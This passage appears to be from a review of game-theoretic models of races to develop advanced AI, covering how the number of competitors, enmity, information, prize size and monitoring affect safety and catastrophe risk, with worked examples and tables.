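In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said the work should stop if the risk was more than about three in a million. Calculations put the risk slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists were using the right theory.

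The physicists faced a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that harms every competitor, no matter who causes it. In the models below, competitors choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and a careless winner can cause such a catastrophe.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the model that most of the later ones build on. It works like this:

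1. Each of $n$ teams gets a random capability, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the race ends.
4. The winner's AI works with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival builds a safe AI. The enmity $e$ is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely in its place. If $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

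The range $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if $\mu$ is 10 but nearly always does if $\mu$ is 0.1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This fairly described AI in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not which methods would work. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

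If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $se$, because enmity matters only if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. The expected cost is $\varepsilon/n$. Nobody wants to change when the gain equals the cost, which gives the formula that Armstrong and colleagues report:

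$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever $\mu$ is at least $ne$.

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity ($e$) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five each choose 0.4. Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same.

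### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. A team with capability $x$ then chooses

$$s = \frac{x}{1+e(n-1)}$$

up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak team knows that it can win only if the others are weak too, and cuts corners.

If every team's capability is public and enmity ($e$) is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. If it were any safer, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. With lower enmity, the second team wouldn't drop them all, so the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$. Two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and an enmity of 1 face a 90 percent chance of disaster. If their capabilities are 1.9 and 0.8, the chance is zero.

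The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Capability range | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
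| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know whether they are strong or weak. Such a team acts as if it were average, and average teams don't take desperate risks. Compared with teams that know only their own capability, teams that also know their rivals' are safer in the rows where enmity is 0.5, but less safe when two bitter enemies compete and capability matters a lot.

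Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

The frontier labs look most like teams whose capabilities are public, and they are often nearly level. The model predicts the least safety under these conditions. A lab that can only guess at its rivals' capabilities still knows those of its own unreleased system, so it also lacks the full ignorance that makes teams safer in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could keep their capabilities secret where enmity is high, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

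### The spread matters relative to the disaster

Enmity combines three payoffs. Call a safe win $V$, a rival's safe win $L$ and a disaster $D$. Then

$$e = \frac{V-L}{V-D}$$

The numerator is the prize spread, and the denominator is what the winner would lose in a disaster. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both by ten, so the teams behave the same way. The table applies the formula for uninformed teams to five teams with $\mu = 1$.

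| Safe win | Rival's safe win | Disaster | Enmity | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 50 | −100 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 500 | −100 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Doubling only the winner's prize makes everyone less careful (third row). Adding 100 to both prizes makes everyone more careful (fourth row), because a disaster would destroy the runner-up's prize too. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, by contrast, adding the same amount to both prizes doesn't change effort.

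The last two rows show why the size of the prize matters in practice. If the prizes grow tenfold but the disaster is no worse, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44. That could happen at a lab whose owners stand to make ever more money but can lose no more than their lives in a disaster. In this model, a bigger prize reduces safety unless the disaster becomes worse in proportion.

### When luck decides part of the race

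In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where $m$ is contest decisiveness and the letter $e$ is, in this formula only, the mathematical constant 2.718. Unlike the Tullock function, this one depends on the difference between the scores and not on their ratio. As $m$ grows, the result approaches Armstrong's.

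Their solution for states that know nothing about capabilities gives these risks when the capability range and enmity are both 1:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 50% |

If cutting corners barely improves a state's chances of winning, it isn't worth the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that any nonzero risk always rises with decisiveness when states know nobody's capability or only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, $m$, then falls slightly once $m$ exceeds about 20.

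Luck also affects whether revealing capabilities is dangerous. If states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In an example with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if $m$ is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that even close rivals gain little from cutting corners. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

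Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If the Soviets had truthfully revealed how few they had, the US might not have hurried. Sputnik, however, showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead in satellites, and the US launched its first satellite four months later. Both cases concern how hard states tried, and they provide little evidence about whether engineers skipped safety checks.

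Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates were much better, the US was spending heavily, and its scientists had stopped publishing. The US was also at war by then, so the change may have had more to do with enmity than with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the US would have accepted less risk if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany.

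They also let the loser affect safety, as when both states run dangerous tests before either wins. If the two states contribute equally to the danger, each gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the last row of the table, the chance of disaster would then rise from 50 to 75 percent.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Competitors may keep racing even when they expect the winner to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

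The three economists find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Market size here seems to mean the number of firms, not sales or the value of the prize. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, says extra resources may improve safety especially when there are fewer players, which fits a cutoff in the number of firms.

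Armstrong's simpler model has a similar cutoff. Suppose a safe win is worth 100, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −100, which makes enmity 0.5. The capability range is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

| Teams | Safety level | Expected value if the team wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33 | −33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −50 |
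| 5 | 0.4 | −20 | −60 |

With five teams, the winner's expected payoff is −20 and a losing team's is −60. Every team would prefer that nobody built the AI, which would leave each with 0, but each would still rather win the race than lose it. As Dziuda says of such firms, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Whether a team should drop out depends on how the others respond. A team in the five-team race wins a fifth of the time, so it expects −52 overall. If it left quietly and the others carried on as before, it would expect −60. If it left publicly, the other four would raise their safety level to 0.5, and it would expect −50, slightly better than staying. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals slow down too.

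The model may explain why some executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and still spend billions building it. They could sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down while seeing no benefit in slowing down alone. This doesn't prove any particular executive is sincere, since a leading firm might also want regulation to keep smaller rivals out.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

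In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Each state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which has a 15 percent chance of disaster if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Losing control of superintelligence costs both states $C$. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how large a part luck plays.

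Suppose the states are equally capable, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The table shows one state's expected payoff, multiplied by 100, if losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 50 | −19 |
| **State races** | 33 | −2.5 |

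If the rival pauses, pausing is better. If the rival races, racing is better. This is the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and either outcome can last. In general, when the states are equally capable, a joint pause is stable if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $s = 0.85$ is the safety of racing and $e$ is again the mathematical constant. Roussel and colleagues derive a similar condition for a state to pause even if its rival races. The two conditions give these thresholds:

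| Winner's advantage | Role of luck ($\sigma$) | Joint pause is stable if $C$ is above | State pauses even if its rival races if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller advantage for the winner and more luck both make it easier for states to pause. Inequality between the states makes it harder, because the weaker state has less to lose by racing. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, which is twice what a state gains by dropping its precautions, the weaker state wins 5 percent of the time when both pause and 18 percent when it alone races. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weaker state will race against a pausing leader unless $C$ is above 3.9.

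Roussel and colleagues present their allowance for a disaster worse than losing the race as a departure from Armstrong, but his model already includes such a disaster whenever enmity is below 1. In his terms, enmity is $W/(1+C)$, which is only 0.25 for the state in the payoff table. Their model is new in allowing only large cuts in safety. If a state could cheat by accepting a 5 percent chance of disaster instead of 15, it would gain less speed but also run less risk, and the threshold for a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. If states could make arbitrarily small cuts, the threshold would be 4. A moratorium would therefore be easier to sustain if states could break it only by cutting safety a lot.

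The word "moratorium" is also misleading here, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and safely gets its full reward. The model therefore describes a slower, safe race more than a ban under which nobody gets superintelligence. A long ban would be less attractive to states that expect great benefits from the technology.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite expert statements, the creation of government safety institutes, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows widespread concern, but a government's decision depends on how its leaders weigh a disaster against losing to a rival, which the polls didn't measure.

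### Why more rivals can raise or lower the risk

Polborn found in 2025 that extra competitors reduce recklessness, whereas in the paper he co-wrote a year later, fragmentation makes the race more dangerous. In the 2025 model, players loosen the restrictions on a technology to make it stronger. If anyone goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the most reckless player sets the risk for all. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in any stable outcome everyone is equally reckless.

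In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the contest is so decisive that 1 percent more strength gives one of two players a 57 percent chance of winning. In the safest stable outcome, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten, but it is also always stable for every player to be completely reckless.

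The two models differ in who bears the risk of a careless step. In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Adding rivals doesn't reduce that danger, but it makes a small step less likely to decide the contest.

Armstrong's assumption is more realistic if the first superintelligence ends the race. If several labs release powerful systems at about the same time, a lab in third place could cause the catastrophe, as in Polborn's model. But Polborn assumes that a given level of restriction is either safe for everybody or for nobody. If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 23 percent, so extra labs would add danger even if each was more careful.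 Polborn's result therefore only weakly supports having many competitors. The 2026 model also assumes that safety uses up resources firms could spend on speed, whereas loosening restrictions in the earlier model carries no direct penalty.

### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In Roussel's model, states stop if the disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the disaster makes no difference once a race is under way. Tan's players choose when to deploy AGI, so the model isn't strictly one-shot, but a single choice is enough to illustrate the argument.

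Suppose a rival will deploy next month whatever a lab does, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and the lab would run the same risk by deploying now. A safe win is worth 100, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth $-D$. Deploying first is worth $80 - 0.2D$, and waiting is worth $-0.2D$, so the lab gains 80 by deploying first, however large $D$ is. If $D$ is above 400, the lab deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

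The argument depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk. Suppose the lab's restraint lowered the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because its rival also felt able to slow down. Waiting would then save $0.1D$, whether or not the lab shared in the benefits. With a safe loss still worth 0, waiting would be better whenever $D$ was above 800. Tan assumes that rivals will keep accelerating, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to respond to a credible commitment. When all labs choose at the same time, none can react to a rival's choice.

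## Racing over time under a shared risk of catastrophe

Real labs can slow down as the danger grows, or watch their rivals and change course. In the models below, competitors who share a risk of catastrophe choose how fast to develop AI or when to stop.

### What a month of delay costs a lab

Gan's model of three frontier labs covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that advances more slowly has more of it when it reaches a given level of capability.

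Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The benefit of slowing down is the hazard that a month of delay by the whole industry would remove. A racing lab accepts the delay only if this benefit exceeds

$$Nr + k(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $k$ is contest decisiveness and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value.

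Suppose the industry is worth 600 if it survives. Half goes to the winner as a prize, and each of the three labs gets 100 whoever wins. If the labs are level, each expects 200. If one lab alone arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points in the baseline, which costs it 5, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. It also waits a month longer for its money, which costs another 0.25 percent. The delay is worth it only if the hazard falls by at least 2.75 percent. But each lab creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month of delay by all three would have to remove three times as much, about 8.3 percent.

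That 8.3 percent has three parts:

- 0.25 percent is the cost of waiting.
- 0.50 percent comes from the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on its rivals and that it therefore ignores.
- 7.5 percent comes from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning changes and each benefits from the others' caution. The labs would then accept any month of delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percent, which is a thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would require.

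| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that can add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the numbers in the first row and fitted $k$ to the 50 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. We can use the model only to estimate how much different incentives would change a race that was already this fast and this dangerous, not to estimate how dangerous the race is.

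In the last row, which looks like a near-total halt, the labs' computing power still doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power a lab had at the start. The long delay therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at today's pace for almost six years while hardly using them to improve their models.

The contest's share of the danger depends on whether it is removed before or after labs start to count all the harm their own research does to the industry. Removing it first, as in the second row, closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If labs count that harm first, they spend 3.1 percent on capability research even with the contest, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters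 because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

### The division of the prize and the number of labs

The next table keeps the industry's value at 600 and changes only how the labs divide it.

| Prize's share of the total | Winner gets | Each loser gets | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Chance of catastrophe |
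|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 150 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 75% | 500 | 50 | 12% | 81% |

With a 25 percent prize, labs devote only about 8 percent of their computing power to capability research. With a 75 percent prize, they devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and serve no customers. As in Armstrong's model, multiplying every payoff by ten would change nothing. Halving the decisiveness of the contest has the same effect as halving the prize's share, because only the product of the two matters.

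More labs also make the race faster. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five. Gan assumes here that extra labs add danger only by making the others speed up. If each new lab brings its own danger instead, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

One lab limiting its own capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. But when the prize is small compared with what losers keep, a slight slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

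Spending more on safety helps, but labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending lowers that chance to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

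If all labs immediately published every capability finding, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a lab's research would help its rivals in the same proportion as it endangered them. Economists usually worry that firms do too little research when competitors can copy it, but here the weaker incentive to do research makes the race safer.

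Publication would be less effective in practice than in the model. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and a lab that kept its best ideas secret could still win. Publication would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. If they joined the race, more labs would have frontier models, and the labs would have no common incentive to slow down.

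### If catastrophe is less likely

Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier fit. A racing lab will delay by a month only if that removes at least 1.7 percent of the hazard, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of this gap. Averaged over both orders of removing the contest and the hazard externality, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, so the externality matters slightly more in this fit.

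If the risk of catastrophe from a race at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research, even if arriving early wins them nothing. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These aren't directly comparable, because the surveys weren't about a race at full speed. But lab leaders with similar views wouldn't need a winner-take-all prize to race this hard, so abolishing the prize would do little to slow them.

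The model has other limits. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so a lab can't react when a rival pulls ahead or when the danger becomes clearer. The common rule is the one that would be best for the labs, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what everyone else would lose by waiting for better AI.

### When to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. They advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Only pushing the frontier further risks disaster, so once both have stopped, they can safely enjoy the profits from what they have built. A disaster before then reduces both firms' profits to zero forever.

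A firm advances a little further if doing so would raise all its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. If the gain is 5 percent, the firm advances when the chance of disaster is 4 percent but stops when it is 6 percent. The size of the profits makes no difference. At a 4 percent chance of disaster, a firm with future profits of 100 gains 5 against an expected loss of 4, and a firm with future profits of 1,000 gains 50 against an expected loss of 40.

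The size of the prize cancels out because the firm can lose only its profits. If its owners could also lose something in a disaster that didn't grow with profits, such as their lives, bigger prizes would make firms go further, just as they make Armstrong's teams less careful.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a score contest, the firms divide a market according to how advanced they are. If the hazard starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at rate $a$, the furthest that either firm will go is

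$$\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

where $\beta$ is how fast a firm's own progress raises the value of the market it serves, and $\gamma$ is how decisive a small lead is. When the firms are level, moving slightly ahead raises a firm's share at the rate $\gamma/2$. The table uses $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $a = 0.4$.

| Decisiveness ($\gamma$) | Gain from advancing when level | Furthest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
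|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

Doubling decisiveness from 0.5 to 1 moves the point at which the firms stop from 2.5 to 3.5 and raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. Neither firm gains market share, because both advance together and each keeps half. A common rule would stop them at 1.0 however decisive the contest was. Without one, each firm goes further because it acts as if its rival were about to stop.

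These are upper limits. With $\gamma = 1$, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the firms end up in. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

A larger market can even shorten the race. In another example, better technology lowers a firm's production costs. Firms in a large market already have wide margins, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage, and they stop racing sooner.

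### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

Firms never go past the upper limit if each can see immediately when the other stops, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the news takes time, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stops first falls behind and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case so dangerous that disaster would strike after one unit of time on average. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, about 1.2 if both race forever, and 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. Stopping together is so much better that a firm will stop first even if its rival takes up to 15 units of time on average to notice, and so probably won't notice before the disaster. With longer average delays, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria.

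Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, with news delayed by an average of two units, the firms can stop together only if each gives its rival at least a 9 percent chance of being rational. Below that, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. A firm is willing to stop first only if it puts that chance above 17 percent.

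Faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. Take two firms that each give the other a 10 percent chance of being rational:

- If news takes two units on average, they can agree to stop on the same day.
- If it takes 1.25 units, the agreement collapses, because each firm would rather keep going for a while and check whether the other has really stopped. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster.
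- If it takes half a unit, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

These percentages are low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous and the profits from stopping are permanent. With a milder danger, firms would need more trust.

The conclusion that danger makes firms stop also depends on stopping being safe. If powerful AI stays dangerous after development ends, a firm can't escape the existing risk by stopping. It can only avoid adding to it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm then stops when its proportional gain falls below

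$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the current hazard, $\lambda'$ is how fast further progress raises it, and $r$ is again the discount rate. With $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda' = 0.1$, a firm that gains 0.3 by advancing stops if the current hazard is 0.1, since the threshold is 0.5. If the hazard is already 0.4, the threshold is only 0.2 and the firm continues. It has so little future left to protect that a bit more danger hardly matters.

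### Pacing instead of stopping

A lab that pauses can usually start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause at 0 to full speed at 1. Safety work advances at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety work can handle the most advanced AI, but the further that AI gets ahead of safety work, the greater the hazard can become. Firms that race always go at full speed, while firms that pace keep level with safety work, and a leader may pause while its rival catches up.

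Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. Two cutoffs determine what can happen:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\alpha$$

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they race. Above the upper cutoff, racing all the time is not an equilibrium, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by pacing for a while. Between the cutoffs, the firms face a trust dilemma, and either racing or pacing can last. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.3 beyond the safe level therefore leads to racing, 1.5 leads to pacing, and 0.9 allows both.

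Faster safety work makes pacing easier because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed, so firms give up less by pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 now rules out permanent racing. Patience can also help, since patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

The prize has a more complicated effect here than in Gan's model. Firms race more readily if they gain more from their own progress, because both cutoffs rise with $\alpha$. But if they lose more from a rival's progress, the lower cutoff falls, from 0.5 to 0.1 when $\beta$ rises from 1 to 1.8. When one firm's gain is mostly the other's loss, racing together makes neither much richer, so both have good reason to prefer a slower pace.

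Pacing also has to start early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety work, safety would take so long to catch up that the firms prefer to keep racing, even if they would have paced when the gap was smaller. If a government waits for clear evidence of danger, firms might no longer want a pause they would have accepted earlier.

### Hidden progress

All this assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other is, but real labs keep their best models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm deploys a new model, and its rival can't see the model until it is deployed. A firm can then race secretly during the delay and build a lead before its rival responds.

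With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. The firms still prefer pacing to racing together, but so slightly that even a short secret head start is worth more to them than continued pacing. Openness matters between the two cutoffs, where firms would like to pace but don't dare. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness helps, and above the upper one, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR's, could reveal private progress before deployment.

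Cheating can also get easier during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to freeze AI at a certain level. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if computing power keeps growing, a secret project can reach that level sooner. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project that would take a year at the start of the pause would take three months once computing power had quadrupled. Inspectors who visited twice a year would catch the year-long project but could miss the three-month one.

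### When waiting gives no protection

Tan's model of pre-emption is much more pessimistic. It concerns the moment when AGI is ready to deploy and each of two countries must lead or follow. If AGI is worth $V$, deployment costs $I$, the AI is safe with probability $q$, and the follower gets a share $S$, the payoffs are

$$\text{leader} = (1-S)qV-(1-q)D-I \qquad \text{follower} = SqV-(1-q)D$$

where $D$ is each country's loss in a catastrophe. The term $(1-q)D$ appears in both, which is why Tan finds that a worse disaster deters nobody.

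Suppose $V = 50$, $I = 10$, $q = 0.8$, $D = 400$ and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth −50 and following is worth −80, so both countries rush to deploy. With the other values fixed, a country would rather lead than follow whenever $V$ is above 12.5, but leading has a positive payoff only when $V$ is above 112.5. The suicide region is the range between these two values. If $D$ doubles to 800, the region extends from 12.5 to 212.5.

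Dividing the prize more equally can remove the incentive to go first. If the follower gets 40 percent of the value in the original example, leading is worth −66 and following −64, so neither country wants to go first, even though the catastrophe is as likely and as bad as before.

Good intentions can make the race worse. If a country believes its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70 percent, following is worth −120 instead of −80. The advantage of leading rises from 30 to 70, and would rise to 110 if $D$ were 800. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It can affect both countries at once, since each may think it is more careful than the other.

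For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. Such a disaster might convince both countries that $D$ is larger, but it wouldn't make following more attractive than leading.

### Which assumptions decide the result

In models other than Tan's, more danger usually slows competitors down, mainly because holding back has benefits. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces the danger from its own research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, holding back can also persuade a rival to slow down. Tan lets safety improve with time but compares leading and following on the same day, so an extra month of safety research never counts in favour of waiting.

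The models may describe different stages of a race. When labs are months away from a dangerous system, they have time to do more safety research, watch one another and respond, so the assumptions in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh are more realistic. Tan's assumptions fit better in the last weeks, if a rival is about to deploy regardless of what others do.

Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race by showing that nobody is close to AGI. Near the end, the country that is behind would learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and it might deploy an unsafe system first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no such final moment, because being behind only lowers their profits. Whether openness about progress makes the end of a race safer therefore depends heavily on how much the loser expects to keep.

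## How competitors behave in experiments and in practice

Most of the racing models assume that competitors know the prize and the danger and choose their best response. Economists have tested this assumption in the laboratory for decades, and researchers have more recently tested it with games that resemble an AI race. The behaviour of real companies and governments is more relevant, but its causes are much harder to identify.

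### An AI race between people

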